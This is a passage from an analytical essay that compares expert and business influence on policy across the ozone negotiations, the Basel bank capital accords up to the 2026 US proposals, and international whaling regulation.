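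British officials and science journalists showed little concern about ozone. Rowlands quotes a 1978 *New Scientist* headline, "Ozone Passion Cooled by the Breath of Sweet Reason", and a British environment official told him that some Europeans thought American policy rested on emotion and scaremongering. British CFC exports earned a good deal of foreign exchange, and ICI had influence with the government. European producers warned that strict controls would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs, and without an American-style boycott, ministers had little reason to test that warning. Culpepper would expect business to win here, and in Europe it did for about ten years.

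### What the public noticed from 1985 to 1987

The best-known evidence against public influence is an American poll from December 1987 and January 1988, a few months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol and shortly before the Senate approved it. According to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Fewer than half of Americans expressed "serious concern" about it. The article does not name the pollster or give the question's wording.

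If the figures are right, ozone was an ordinary worry, well short of a national alarm. They probably overstate concern during the negotiations, because the poll was taken after scientists had announced the results of the Antarctic flights. They also don't measure concern in 1975, when Americans were avoiding spray cans. And people may have been quite worried about ozone despite its middling rank on a list of environmental problems, since they may have been very worried about the thirteen above it.

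Press coverage supports the same conclusion, but the evidence has a similar gap. Dialogue Earth cites the United Nations' official history of the ozone issue for a count of stories in ten leading newspapers from 1977 to 1985. The New York Times ran about 20 in 1982, and all ten papers together printed fewer than that in every other year. By 1977 the boycott had already had most of its effect, so the count shows only that the press had lost interest by the time diplomats were drafting the Vienna Convention, not that it had never been interested.

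The gap between German and American press coverage was larger just before the Montreal conference. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, found two reports on the subject in the German press in the preceding weeks and eight in the New York Times alone. Even eight articles in several weeks is modest for a newspaper of that size.

American officials and campaigners were trying to raise these numbers. Winfried Lang, an Austrian diplomat who took part in the talks, recalled that the American delegation used its media contacts to build public expectations that would push reluctant governments, mainly European ones, towards substantial cuts. He left open whether this worked or whether the Europeans changed their minds on their own. American environmental groups also campaigned in Britain, and by early 1987 they had obtained television interviews,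 press articles and questions in Parliament. In April the British government asked the State Department to restrain them. The request shows that the government had noticed the pressure, but that pressure came from a few activists and the journalists they briefed, and there is no sign that British shoppers had joined in.

In 1988 Friends of the Earth launched a boycott of CFC aerosols in Britain, committees in both houses of Parliament criticised the government's position, and the European consumers' federation threatened its own boycott. The share of Britons who had chosen a product for environmental reasons rose from 19 per cent in 1988 to 50 per cent in 1990. The Green Party won 15 per cent of the British vote in the 1989 European elections. In the United States, Gallup (2000) lists ozone depletion among the issues behind the unusually high environmental concern of 1989, along with heavy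 coverage of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

All this came too late to affect the Montreal Protocol, but it could have affected the phase-out that governments agreed in London in 1990. Rowlands thinks the boycott contributed to Britain's change of policy. He notes that it began when there was no government regulation, which is hard to reconcile with Haas's view that campaigners only reinforced existing rules. The Ozone Trends Panel had also reported that spring, so ministers faced more alarming findings and angrier consumers at almost the same time. Nobody has separated the two effects, and the public anger was partly a reaction to the science.

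### The industry explanation

A third group of writers gives more weight to the companies. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* deals mainly with the years after 1987, but its argument also applies to earlier ones. He thinks chemical firms had "technological power" because only they could develop and sell substitutes for CFCs. Governments never seriously considered doing the research themselves, so the firms' investment decisions shaped what ministers believed was feasible.

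DuPont, the largest producer, spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. Dialogue Earth reports that the company identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. In 1986 DuPont endorsed an international limit on the growth of CFC emissions, which in Falkner's view destroyed the industry's united front. Many observers at the time suspected DuPont of wanting a treaty that would create a market for its new products.

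American producers also disliked being the only ones under strict rules. The aerosol ban had reduced their sales at home while European firms carried on, and Europe overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions. Grundmann argues that American companies wanted a level playing field and hoped to turn their early disadvantage into a lead. They also risked more American regulation if the talks failed. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain DuPont's strategy by the declining profitability of CFCs and the company's promising alternatives, but also by the threat of domestic regulation and the political effect of the ozone hole.

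This account explains several things that a history of the science leaves unclear. American and European producers read the same research but took opposite positions, and an obvious reason is that their markets differed. The account also explains why DuPont insisted that as many countries as possible join, since a treaty with few members would have let production move abroad. And it helps explain why governments could tighten the protocol so quickly. In 1988 the trade press expected no commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont was promising it by the end of 1990. When governments agreed in June 1990 to phase out CFCs, they knew that replacements were on the way.

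The industry explanation fits the 1970s less well. DuPont fought the first regulations. It warned in 1975 of "tremendous economic dislocation", and one of its executives told a Senate panel that the link between chlorine and ozone loss was purely speculative. It began seriously looking for substitutes only after its customers and regulators turned against CFCs.

The delay from 1980 to 1986 also suggests that having a substitute was not enough to make DuPont support a treaty, since it could have done so when it patented the process. Falkner writes that the company decided in 1986 to "revive" its research programme, which implies that the work had lapsed. It lapsed at roughly the time Washington lost interest in new rules. The threat of regulation seems to have prompted research at least as much as research prompted regulation. Karen Litfin, a political scientist quoted by Dialogue Earth, compared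 the problem to the chicken and the egg, because companies would not develop substitutes without rules and many officials would not make rules without the promise of substitutes.

DuPont's interests do not explain the size of the American demand either. The company wanted to cap emissions, and American industry argued that a freeze might be justified but cuts were not, yet the State Department asked for cuts of up to 95 per cent. The production dates make it unlikely that American firms had secretly developed substitutes and stood to gain from harsh limits, as European officials suspected. DuPont was still several years from selling a replacement, so backing limits was a gamble, and its British rival ICI expected to open its own HFC-134a plant only months after DuPont.

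### Framing and the people who did it

Sunstein values the boycott highly, but he gives a different reason for the American position in 1987. He thinks the United States acted in line with a comparison of its own costs and benefits, and would have gained from the controls even if no other country had adopted them. Reagan's budget office opposed strong controls, while the EPA favoured them. The dispute ended after the president's Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either industry's or the EPA's cost estimates. The Senate had meanwhile voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action.

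The economists' study came too late to explain why the State Department had asked for deep cuts in November 1986, though it helps explain why the request survived. The study also depended on what other experts believed, because economists can put a price on a death from skin cancer but need someone else to estimate how many deaths there will be. The Council and the EPA both expected more than five million extra deaths by 2165.

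That figure illustrates Litfin's main criticism of Haas. In her book *Ozone Discourses* (1994), she argues that agreement among scientists mattered less than how people framed the science, meaning which findings they stressed and in what terms. "Knowledge brokers", who translated research for policymakers and often did none themselves, did much of this framing. In the mid-1980s, they could truthfully tell a minister either that models predicted no global ozone loss for at least twenty years if emissions stayed constant, or that millions of Americans would die over a long enough period if emissions kept growing. Spread evenly over the 178 years from 1987, five million deaths come to about 28,000 a year, but most of them would fall late in the period. The total therefore depends heavily on how far ahead a government looks, and chemistry cannot settle how far that should be.

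Litfin also objected, in a passage that Dunlop quotes, that Haas's approach neglects how scientific information often "simply rationalises or reinforces existing political conflicts". The response to the joint assessment of the mid-1980s supports her. The European Commission had helped to sponsor it, so the Americans and Europeans had the same findings when formal talks began, but they still wanted very different treaties. The Americans saw the remaining uncertainty as a reason to act early, while the Europeans wanted to wait because of it.

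Haas can reasonably answer that the EPA and State Department officials who did much of the brokering belonged to the expert community he described. He expected influence to depend on access as well as agreement, and the American scientists had more access. On that reading, he and Litfin are partly disputing what to call the same people. But her criticism still partly holds, because the people who presented the research chose a long time horizon, and in doing so decided how much to care for people not yet born. In Haas's terms, that choice was a principled belief, and it helped the American case as much as the causal beliefs did.

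Framing had limits. Molina and Rowland's chemistry had survived more than ten years of attack by 1986, and without it no choice of end date would have produced an estimate of five million deaths. The brokers could choose only among results that other scientists accepted, and the range of those results narrowed as the assessments improved.

### Scientists who campaigned

Grundmann's criticism starts from a common official story about Montreal, in which governments acted because scientists finally presented a united view. The story has some basis. Robert Watson of NASA told him that in the early 1980s there were six reports on the ozone layer, from bodies including the European Community, NASA and the British government. Industry pointed to the differences between them, so Watson persuaded scientists from many countries to write a single assessment.

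Grundmann accepts that governments used these joint reports to justify controls, but doubts that the reports led to the controls. He thinks rising public concern was much more important, and that a transnational network that included advocacy scientists created that concern. Rowland, Molina and Crutzen spoke to journalists, testified to legislators and called publicly for a ban on CFCs. In the United States, the press took up their case, consumers switched products, and the government banned most aerosols while many scientists still doubted the danger. These events, from 1974 to 1978, are strong evidence that a democracy can act on a hypothesis without waiting for scientific consensus.

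Grundmann is less convincing on the negotiations themselves. He points out that the most important consensus report, from the Ozone Trends Panel, appeared only in 1988, the year after Montreal, but the joint assessment that Watson organised had already come out in 1986. He also says that the panel agreed on the fall in global ozone without agreeing on its causes. This is fairer for the global decline than for the Antarctic hole, which the panel attributed to CFCs and halons.

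His press counts are weak evidence too. Government action may lead to more newspaper articles as easily as the articles lead to action, and West Germany was moving towards eliminating CFCs by 2000 even though he counted only two articles there. Several writers whom Rowlands cites attribute the German change to pressure from voters. Those voters could have cared a great deal about the environment in general while reading almost nothing about ozone, in which case counting articles on ozone would underestimate their influence.

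Haas and Grundmann credit many of the same people. Rowland, Molina and Crutzen belong to Haas's community and are also Grundmann's leading advocates. The two accounts differ on how the scientists influenced policy. Haas says they persuaded officials or worked alongside them, while Grundmann says they persuaded the public, which then pressed the officials. Sales figures support Grundmann's account for the United States in the 1970s. Haas's account fits 1986 better, when the public was paying only moderate attention and EPA staff were preparing the proposals.

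### Toke and Dunlop on environmental groups

David Toke raised a related objection in the journal *Politics* in 1999. As Dunlop reports it, he argued that Haas gave experts too much credit for shaping what governments want and gave interest groups and social movements too little. He traced this to positivism, by which he meant the belief that scientists have special access to the truth. On this view, environmental groups have no knowledge of their own and can only amplify scientists' findings.

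Dunlop replied in 2000 that Toke had found a real fault but mistaken its cause. Haas treats knowledge as what a group of experts currently agrees on, judged by the group's own tests, and expects later discoveries to revise it. Dunlop sees the influence of Thomas Kuhn here, the historian who described science as the work of communities with shared assumptions. Her example is the ozone case, in which the scientists committed themselves to Molina and Rowland's hypothesis and urged it on officials and the public before anyone had confirmed it. They presented it as a consensus and did not claim it was proven.

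But Dunlop agrees with Toke that Haas cannot explain how experts deal with other groups. His case studies mention campaigners and rivals without analysing how they related to the experts. She attributes this to how he built the concept and to a shortage of hard tests. She proposes no longer treating his four shared elements as equally fixed. Experts could hold firm on what causes a problem while adjusting their policy aims to win allies, and researchers could study when this happens.

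Her reply is persuasive on Haas's philosophy, but Toke's complaint about campaigners does not depend on that. Rowlands reports that no conservation group attended the Vienna conference in 1985, but several took an active part in the technical debate before Montreal. Benedick wrote that their ideas and actions "often proved critical" to success. Peter Usher of UNEP told Rowlands that the campaigners helped keep the process on track, but that governments could have made the treaty without them. Usher belonged to Haas's community, so he had a stake in who got the credit. Campaigners could also use lawsuits, a tool the scientists lacked. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American group, sued the EPA to force it towards stronger controls, and Rowlands calls the lawsuit instrumental in prompting American action.

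### What early concern made possible

The boycott had mostly ended by 1978, but its effects lasted. American producers had lost most of their aerosol business and so had less to defend. When the American government began supporting international controls in 1983, it could ask other countries for an aerosol ban that would cost its own industry almost nothing. The law that Congress passed in 1977, while ozone was still in the news, also remained in force after press coverage declined.

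Congress and the Ford administration had taken the hypothesis seriously from the beginning and might have produced the same law without the boycott. But an aerosol ban would have been much harder to pass if most Americans had still been buying the cans. European governments had access to much the same research but faced weaker pressure from consumers, and they did far less, though the comparison is rough.

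Other countries' records suggest that early rules mattered in their own right. Canada and Norway banned CFC aerosols soon after the United States did, and both favoured early action before Montreal, although neither had a member on the chart of Haas's community. Their bans in the 1970s are a better guide to their later positions than their number of prominent experts. But giving up CFCs may simply have cost them little both times, and two countries are too few to rule that out.

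Early public concern explains much less about what the American negotiators asked for. Shoppers had given up aerosol hairspray and deodorant but kept their refrigerators and air conditioners. The proposal of November 1986 would have covered nearly every use of CFCs, and it came from officials who had followed the science at a time when ozone was a low priority for the public. These experts set the aim, but the public's earlier concern helped them. Without the boycott and the ban that followed it, DuPont would have been in much the same position as ICI, with a large aerosol market to protect and no foreign rivals profiting from rules that it alone had to obey. The scientists and their allies would then have had to persuade the US government over the opposition of the world's largest CFC producer.

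## Bank capital rules and the advantage of industry when the public is not watching

Before 2008, hardly anyone outside banking and government worried about bank capital, although it largely determines whether a bank survives heavy losses. The ozone layer, by contrast, had worried Americans for several years before diplomats took it up. Central bankers and supervisors from a dozen countries agreed on a common minimum for bank capital in 1988 and rewrote the rule in 2004. Haas's theory predicts that they would have a lot of influence, because they had expertise and official posts and voters left them alone, but the banks were paying close attention.

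### What the 8 per cent rule required

A bank's capital is mainly money from its shareholders and profits it has kept, which it does not have to repay. Losses reduce capital first. A bank that funds 100 million of loans and bonds with 5 million of capital and 95 million of deposits can still repay every depositor if it loses 4 million, but not if it loses 7 million.

The Basel Accord of 1988 required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. At least half had to be core capital, meaning shareholders' equity and disclosed reserves. The rest could include weaker forms, such as debt that a bank repays only after paying its other creditors.

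| Asset | Amount (millions) | Risk weight | Weighted amount (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds from a rich country | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Home mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Company loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

This bank needs 8 per cent of 60 million, or 4.8 million, in capital. If it swaps half its company loans for government bonds, its weighted assets fall to 40 million and it needs only 3.2 million.

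Banks dislike high capital requirements because shareholders expect a better return than depositors do. Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, imagines two banks with $100 of assets each, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If shareholders in both demand a 50 per cent return, the first bank must earn $2.50 for them and the second only $1.25, so the second can charge its customers less. In practice, shareholders of the safer bank might accept a lower return, and economists still disagree about how much capital costs. But governments believed the difference mattered. A country that raised its requirements alone would handicap its banks, and Kapstein found that states had often loosened their rules to give their banks an advantage.

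### How the central bankers reached agreement

The committee that wrote the accord grew out of a bank failure. In 1974 German supervisors closed Bankhaus Herstatt partway through a day of currency trading, after it had collected German marks but before it had paid for them. The closure left banks around the world unpaid, and the central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries set up what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision.

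*Governance pattern and market structure* (Blom 2009) follows the committee's work up to 2004, drawing partly on interviews with officials. At first the governors did not want a common capital standard, largely because their own banks opposed one. They wanted only to stop capital from falling further. At the 17 largest American banks, equity had dropped from 5.15 per cent of total assets in 1970 to 3.69 per cent in 1980.

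In 1982 Mexico and then other Latin American countries struggled to repay their loans from Western banks. The International Monetary Fund needed more money to lend to them, and the US Congress had to approve the American share. Congress would agree only if American banks faced stricter rules. The banks objected that purely American rules would help their foreign competitors, and Paul Volcker, chair of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), supported the banks. Congress settled for telling the Fed to seek an international minimum. Like DuPont a few years later, the banks preferred rules that also bound their rivals.

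Most of the Basel Committee greeted the American proposal "with a yawn", according to an insider whom Blom quotes. The Bank of England was more interested because it had used a risk-weighted ratio since 1980 and supervised many American banks in London. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard. Other governments now had to consider that the two countries might shut banks with weaker rules out of New York and London, and American authorities delayed licences for several Japanese banks.

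Japan's finance ministry did not think its banks needed more capital, but it joined the two countries in September 1987. In return, Japanese banks could count 45 per cent of the paper gains on their shareholdings as capital. Tokyo share prices collapsed after 1989, wiping out much of this capital. Other governments also bargained for their own banks. France, for example, wanted to count the reserves its banks had built up against bad loans to Latin America.

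The risk weights reflected who took part in the talks, which included no country outside the OECD. Lending to the Turkish government required no capital because Turkey belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while a dollar loan to the government of Singapore required the full 8 per cent.

### Why Kapstein did not call them an epistemic community

Kapstein returned to the accord in *Between power and purpose* (1992), published in the same special issue as Haas's introduction. He does not claim that the central bankers formed an epistemic community. They all believed that a run on one international bank could lead to a global catastrophe, but they did not at first agree on what to do. In Haas's terms, they shared a causal belief but had no common policy enterprise. Kapstein credits the uniform standard to the political power and shared purpose of the United States and Britain.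 *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) also starts from the dominance of these two financial centres to explain why other countries adopted similar rules.

Haas's discussion of alliances between officials of different governments offers a way to check this. Haas asks whether the officials' interests come from their posts or from beliefs they would keep pursuing after leaving office. The Fed's negotiators were carrying out a bargain between Congress and the banks, which suggests that their posts mattered more.

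Expertise still shaped the rule. The Bank of England had adopted risk weighting two years before the debt crisis, and the American system drew on the British one. Kapstein's 1989 article listed shared knowledge as a cause of the accord, alongside market forces and leadership by powerful states. Supervisors largely decided the standard's form, but Congress created the demand for it, and the threat of losing access to New York and London made other governments take it seriously.

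### Culpepper's quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper developed his theory in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Thousands of workers can lose their jobs in a hostile takeover, yet voters rarely follow the rules on takeovers. Culpepper found that these rules mostly followed the wishes of organised managers, whichever party was in power. Dutch managers wanted to keep their defences against takeovers and largely did. Large French companies gave up the cross-shareholdings that had protected them, and France became more open to takeovers, though voters had not asked for this.

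Culpepper thinks managers win mainly because they can afford skilled lobbyists, they sit on the working groups that draft rules, and politicians and journalists defer to their knowledge of how companies work. He gives campaign donations less weight. A politician who challenges managers on an obscure subject has a lot to learn and few votes to gain. When the public cares, the politician has a reason to learn the subject, and deferring to business becomes risky. Culpepper's contrasting case is executive pay, which angered voters and made it harder for managers to get their way.

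Haas and Culpepper agree that when the public is not watching, a few well-informed people have a lot of influence over policy. Haas expects these people to be experts who would change their advice if the evidence changed, while Culpepper expects managers whose knowledge serves their companies. The two theories are hard to tell apart when experts and firms want the same thing. Basel II, the revised accord of 2004, is a useful test because supervisors and banks agreed on some parts of it and fought over others.

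### How banks came to use their own models

The 1988 weights were so crude that banks soon found ways around them. Every company loan had the same weight, so a bank could earn more on the same capital by lending to weaker companies. It could also package loans and sell them to investors in ways that reduced its required capital more than its risk. By 1999 a working group of the Basel Committee had found that this avoidance was large and growing fast, especially among the biggest banks.

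Meanwhile, large banks had built statistical models of their own risks. When the Basel Committee proposed a capital charge for trading losses in 1993, banks asked to use these models to calculate it, and the committee allowed this within strict limits in 1996. The banks then wanted the same treatment for loans. The Group of Thirty, a think tank of senior bankers, officials and academics, argued for a new approach in 1997, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York held similar views. The New York Fed's president became chairman of the Basel Committee in 1998, and the committee announced a new accord a year later.

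Basel II let approved banks estimate how likely each borrower was to default. In the advanced version, banks also estimated how much they would lose in a default. The committee's formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement. For a $100 company loan, the 1988 accord required $8. The new formula required about $7.40 if the borrower's yearly chance of default was one in 100, and about $2.40 if it was one in 1,000. Both figures assume that the loan had two and a half years to run and that the bank would lose 45 per cent in a default.

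A bank with 200 borrowers in the safer group would expect one default in five years. With so few defaults, its supervisor could not easily tell whether the true rate was twice as high. If it was, the bank should have held about $3.50 for each loan. Banks therefore had a motive to underestimate risk and some room to do so.

### Whether the banks captured the committee

Regulatory capture means that an agency serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. The consultations on Basel II give some reason to suspect it. Blom counted 257 responses to the committee's second draft, and about 70 per cent came from financial firms, their associations and consultants. Another 18 per cent came from supervisory authorities, some of which had written their responses with their own banks. He found one campaign group among the respondents, from the Bronx. The large international banks got permission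 to use internal models, which Blom calls their most important demand.

Banks also got much of what they wanted on operational risk, the risk of losses from events such as fraud and earthquakes. Supervisors wanted a capital charge for it, and banks objected that nobody could measure it well. The supervisors kept the charge but weakened it in successive drafts, until sophisticated banks could largely calculate it themselves. Blom thinks the supervisors' initial persistence complicates a simple account of regulatory capture. The outcome is closer to what Culpepper would expect.

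Researchers disagree about how far banks captured the committee. The political scientist Ranjit Lall argued in *From Failure to Failure* (2012) that large international banks got favourable rules because they reached the committee before smaller banks and other groups understood what was at stake. Kevin Young, in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012), found that bank lobbyists had plenty of access to the committee but that supervisors often rejected their demands. Both findings could be true if the banks lost many small arguments and won a few that were worth much more, a pattern that a count of accepted and rejected demands would not show.

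Supervisors may also have allowed the models because they believed in them. Blom describes a community of supervisors and bankers who agreed on the problem and drew on a narrow range of arguments, so a proposal to abandon risk weights would have had little chance. If he is right, the banks did not need to corrupt or pressure anyone on this point. The committee probably included people who met much of Haas's definition, but they had learned some of their causal beliefs from the firms they regulated.

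Basel II attracted public attention once, in Germany. Associations of small companies feared that the new weights would make their loans more expensive, and the dispute reached the newspapers during an election campaign. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder threatened to veto any European law based on the accord, and the committee lowered the weights for companies without a credit rating. The attention helped small businesses but did not make banks safer.

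### What changed after 2008

The financial crisis that peaked in 2008 made bank capital a public issue, as governments used taxpayers' money to rescue banks. Basel II cannot have caused much of the crisis in the United States, because US regulators had delayed it until at least 2008 and planned to apply it to only about 20 of the largest banks. But the crisis showed that banks and their models had badly underestimated some risks.

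The Basel Committee responded in 2010 with Basel III. Earlier rules had in effect let a bank hold common equity, the capital that absorbs losses best, equal to only 2 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Basel III raised this to 4.5 per cent, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent. The invented bank with 60 million of risk-weighted assets would have needed 1.2 million of common equity before and 4.2 million afterwards. The largest banks also had to meet a surcharge. In Britain, capital levels had fallen for a long time before the crisis, but afterwards they rose despite intense lobbying.

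This fits Culpepper's prediction, but bank failures had also changed what supervisors believed, and that alone could have led to stricter rules. Neither the public anger nor the new evidence produced everything that critics wanted. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, for example, called for equity of 20 to 30 per cent of total assets, without risk weights.

The committee's 2017 decision to restrict the models is better evidence for Haas. Public anger had probably faded by then, yet supervisors kept revising their beliefs. Banks could no longer use models for operational risk, and the total from their remaining models could not fall below 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard weights. If the standard method gave the invented bank 60 million of weighted assets and its models gave 30 million, it would have to use 43.5 million. But the committee cannot make law, so each country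 still had to adopt these limits.

### The American rules in late 2026

The United States has not yet adopted the final parts of Basel III. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, proposed a version in July 2023 and outlined a milder one in September 2024. His successor, Michelle Bowman, led work on the version that US regulators proposed in March 2026. Banking Dive, a trade news site, reports the changes in required capital for the largest banks.

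| Version | Change in required capital |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Up 19% |
| September 2024 | Up 9% |
| March 2026, Basel III rule alone | Up 1.4% |
| March 2026, with changes to the surcharge and stress tests | Down 4.8% |

These are percentages of the existing requirement, so a 4.8 per cent cut would lower a requirement of 10 per cent of weighted assets to about 9.5 per cent. In his dissent, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026), Barr adds the effect of an earlier change to another capital rule and puts the total reduction for the biggest banks at 6 per cent of one broader measure of capital, or $60 billion. He also counts more than 20 important ways the proposal is weaker than the international standard.

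One of Barr's examples is a consequential detail that few voters would notice. The capital surcharge on the largest banks rises with their use of short-term borrowing, which lenders can withdraw quickly in a panic. Regulators meant this borrowing to make up 20 per cent of the score that determines the surcharge, but its share reached about 30 per cent because banks relied on it more than expected. The 2026 proposal would change the formula to bring the share back to 20 per cent. Barr instead takes the higher share as a sign that the danger was greater than regulators had thought.

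More surprisingly, the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) would stop banks from using their own models to calculate capital requirements for loans and operational risk, but would still allow models for trading risk. American banks would lose what large banks had most wanted from Basel II, but this would probably matter little to them, since the largest already have to calculate their requirements by the standard method as well. For trading risk, Barr says, the standard method would cap what a bank's own model could require, whereas Basel III uses it to set a minimum.

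Supporters of the package have a reasonable argument. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) says capital would remain substantially higher than before the crisis, and Bowman says the changes remove overlapping requirements. Five banking associations called the package an "important step forward". But *Courting Crisis* (2026), a post by Kress and other academics, argues that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules. Valdés Viera also opposed them in *Statement* (2026), for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform.

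Campaigners are therefore more active than they were on Basel II, but this does not show that many voters are following the subject. What economists learned about bank losses can hardly explain the swing from a 19 per cent increase to a 4.8 per cent cut in under three years. The swing fits Culpepper's expectation that business regains ground as public attention fades. But control of the White House also changed in 2025, and the new president's choice of regulators could explain much of the swing even if public attention did not change.

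*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed voted 6–1 in September to complete the stress test changes. The capital rules are not yet final, but Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters).

### Why banks were not caught unprepared

Mediterranean governments also regulated industry while the public paid little attention, but firms there noticed late and could not tell at first what the rules would cost them. Banks, by contrast, were lobbying Congress about capital before any international standard existed. Once there was one, each new draft contained numbers that a bank could apply to its own loans to estimate the cost.

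Banks also had information that the supervisors needed. A supervisor who wants to know how often a certain kind of borrower defaults usually has to ask the banks. Marine scientists, by contrast, could study currents and mercury in fish without help from factory owners, who usually knew little about either.

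## Whaling and the scientists who lost influence when the public took notice

Whaling companies, like banks, took an interest in the rules on their industry long before the public did. Governments set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC) under a treaty of 1946, and for about twenty years its catch limits suited the whalers. In *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, an article in Haas's special issue, Peterson (1992) describes three groups that competed to influence the IWC: managers of whaling companies, cetologists (scientists who study whales) and environmental campaigners. Peterson regards only the cetologists as an epistemic community, and finds that they shaped particular policies only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Before that the managers had more influence, and afterwards the campaigners did.

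The treaty hardly changed in these decades, while public interest in whales rose from almost nothing to a great deal. The IWC is therefore a good case for studying how public attention affects experts' influence.

### Counting whales by their oil

The IWC at first limited the yearly Antarctic catch to 16,000 "blue whale units", each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The biologist Sidney Holt, in *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, traces the unit to the 1930s, when whaling companies restricted output to keep up the price of whale oil and assumed that a blue whale yielded about 110 barrels. *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission* (Andresen 1993) describes the limit as little more than a guess by three scientists. One of them recalled that the other two preferred 16,000 to 15,000 or 20,000 because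 it "looked more reliable".

A limit on oil could not protect any one species. Statistics Norway's catch figures for two seasons before the Antarctic catch collapsed in the early 1960s show this when converted into units.

| Species | Whales per unit | Killed, earlier season | Units | Killed, later season | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 5,130 | 5,130 | 1,239 | 1,239 |
| Fin | 2 | 22,527 | 11,264 | 27,575 | 13,788 |
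| Humpback | 2.5 | 1,556 | 622 | 1,338 | 535 |
| Sei | 6 | 530 | 88 | 4,309 | 718 |
| Total | | 29,743 | 17,104 | 34,461 | 16,280 |

The catch fell by only 5 per cent when measured in units, but whalers killed 76 per cent fewer blue whales in the later season and made up most of the lost oil with fin and sei whales. Crews still had good reason to shoot any remaining blue whale they met, because it yielded as much oil as two fin whales and took only one chase.

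The treaty also barred the IWC from dividing the catch limit among countries or restricting the number of factory ships. The season closed when the fleets together reached the limit, so each company raced to take as much as it could. *Evidence for increases in Antarctic blue whales based on Bayesian modelling* (2004) estimates that hunting reduced Antarctic blue whales from 239,000 to about 360 by 1973. Whalers had done much of this damage before the IWC existed, but until 1972 they kept killing blue whales faster than the population could replace them.

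### Scientists with access but little influence

The public took almost no interest in the early years. Peterson infers this from reports that the US air force was still using killer whales for strafing practice in the mid-1960s. Cetologists had regular access to the people who set the limits, but their advice did little to lower them. The IWC had a Scientific Committee from 1950, and the American commissioner from 1949 to 1968, Remington Kellogg, was a trained cetologist.

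In 1955 hardly anyone was doing quantitative research on whale stocks. Most members of the Scientific Committee came to think that the catch limit was too high, but they found it hard to say by how much. This was one reason governments left the limit roughly where it was.

The rules also favoured the whaling countries. A new limit needed three-quarters of the votes, and any government that objected within 90 days was exempt from it. Kellogg had a vote, but his country had no Antarctic whaling fleet for him to restrain. In 1959 Norway and the Netherlands left the IWC in a dispute over national shares of the catch, and the commission set no limit for the next two seasons.

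### A few years of scientific influence

In 1961 the IWC asked three specialists in population dynamics, including Holt, to assess the stocks independently. Gambell, who was the IWC's secretary, describes in *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (1993) how they brought in mathematical methods from fisheries research and worked out how many whales each stock could replace in a year. In 1963 the IWC banned the hunting of humpbacks south of the equator and of blue whales in most Antarctic waters. In 1965 it agreed to bring the total catch below what the stocks could replace, and it first did so in 1967.

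The scientists had also started to make threats. The Scientific Committee's chair threatened to resign, and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which was helping with the assessments, warned that it would stop if governments used its findings only to deplete whales more efficiently.

But by then the whalers had less to lose. They took only about 4,500 units in 1965 and could no longer find enough whales to reach their quotas. Most countries gave up Antarctic whaling because it was no longer profitable, and by the end of the decade only Japan and the Soviet Union were still doing it. Andresen thinks this decline mattered at least as much as the better advice.

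In 1972 the IWC finally replaced the blue whale unit with separate limits for each species. That year, a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on all commercial whaling. According to Goodman (2017), *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee*, the Scientific Committee agreed by consensus that science could not justify a ban on hunting every stock. Goodman has served on Japan's delegation and favours whaling, but he cites the committee's own report.

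The IWC adopted a new management procedure in 1974, partly in response to the campaign for a moratorium. The procedure was the scientists' greatest success, but they later lost influence to the same campaign.

The procedure relied on the idea of a maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a stock can replace every year. A stock produces few surplus whales when it is near its natural size or very small. The surplus is largest in between, at perhaps 50 to 60 per cent of the original number. For example, a stock that originally numbered 100,000 might be most productive at 60,000, where it could replace 2,000 whales a year.

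| Estimated stock | Category | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Above 72,000 | Initial management stock | Normally up to 1,800 |
| 60,000 to 72,000 | Sustained management stock | Up to 1,800 |
| 54,000 to 60,000 | Sustained management stock | Falls progressively below 1,800 |
| Below 54,000 | Protection stock | 0 |

This was far better than counting oil, but it required precise figures that the scientists did not have. If their estimate of a stock fell from 61,000 whales one year to 53,000 the next, a drop of 13 per cent, the limit would fall from 1,800 to none. Gambell reports that estimates did change from year to year, and that limits swung widely as a result. By the early 1980s the Scientific Committee could hardly agree on advice for any stock that whalers were still allowed to hunt.

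### How campaigners got their majority

During the 1970s the whale became perhaps the best-known symbol of the environmental movement. Campaigners organised consumer boycotts and steered small boats between harpoon guns and whales. Five international organisations sent observers to the IWC in 1965, and in the 1980s about 50 campaign groups usually did. These numbers measure the activity of organised groups better than public feeling, but Andresen describes strong public support for the campaign, especially in the United States and Britain. Most governments also had no whalers, so opposing whaling was an easy way for them to look green.

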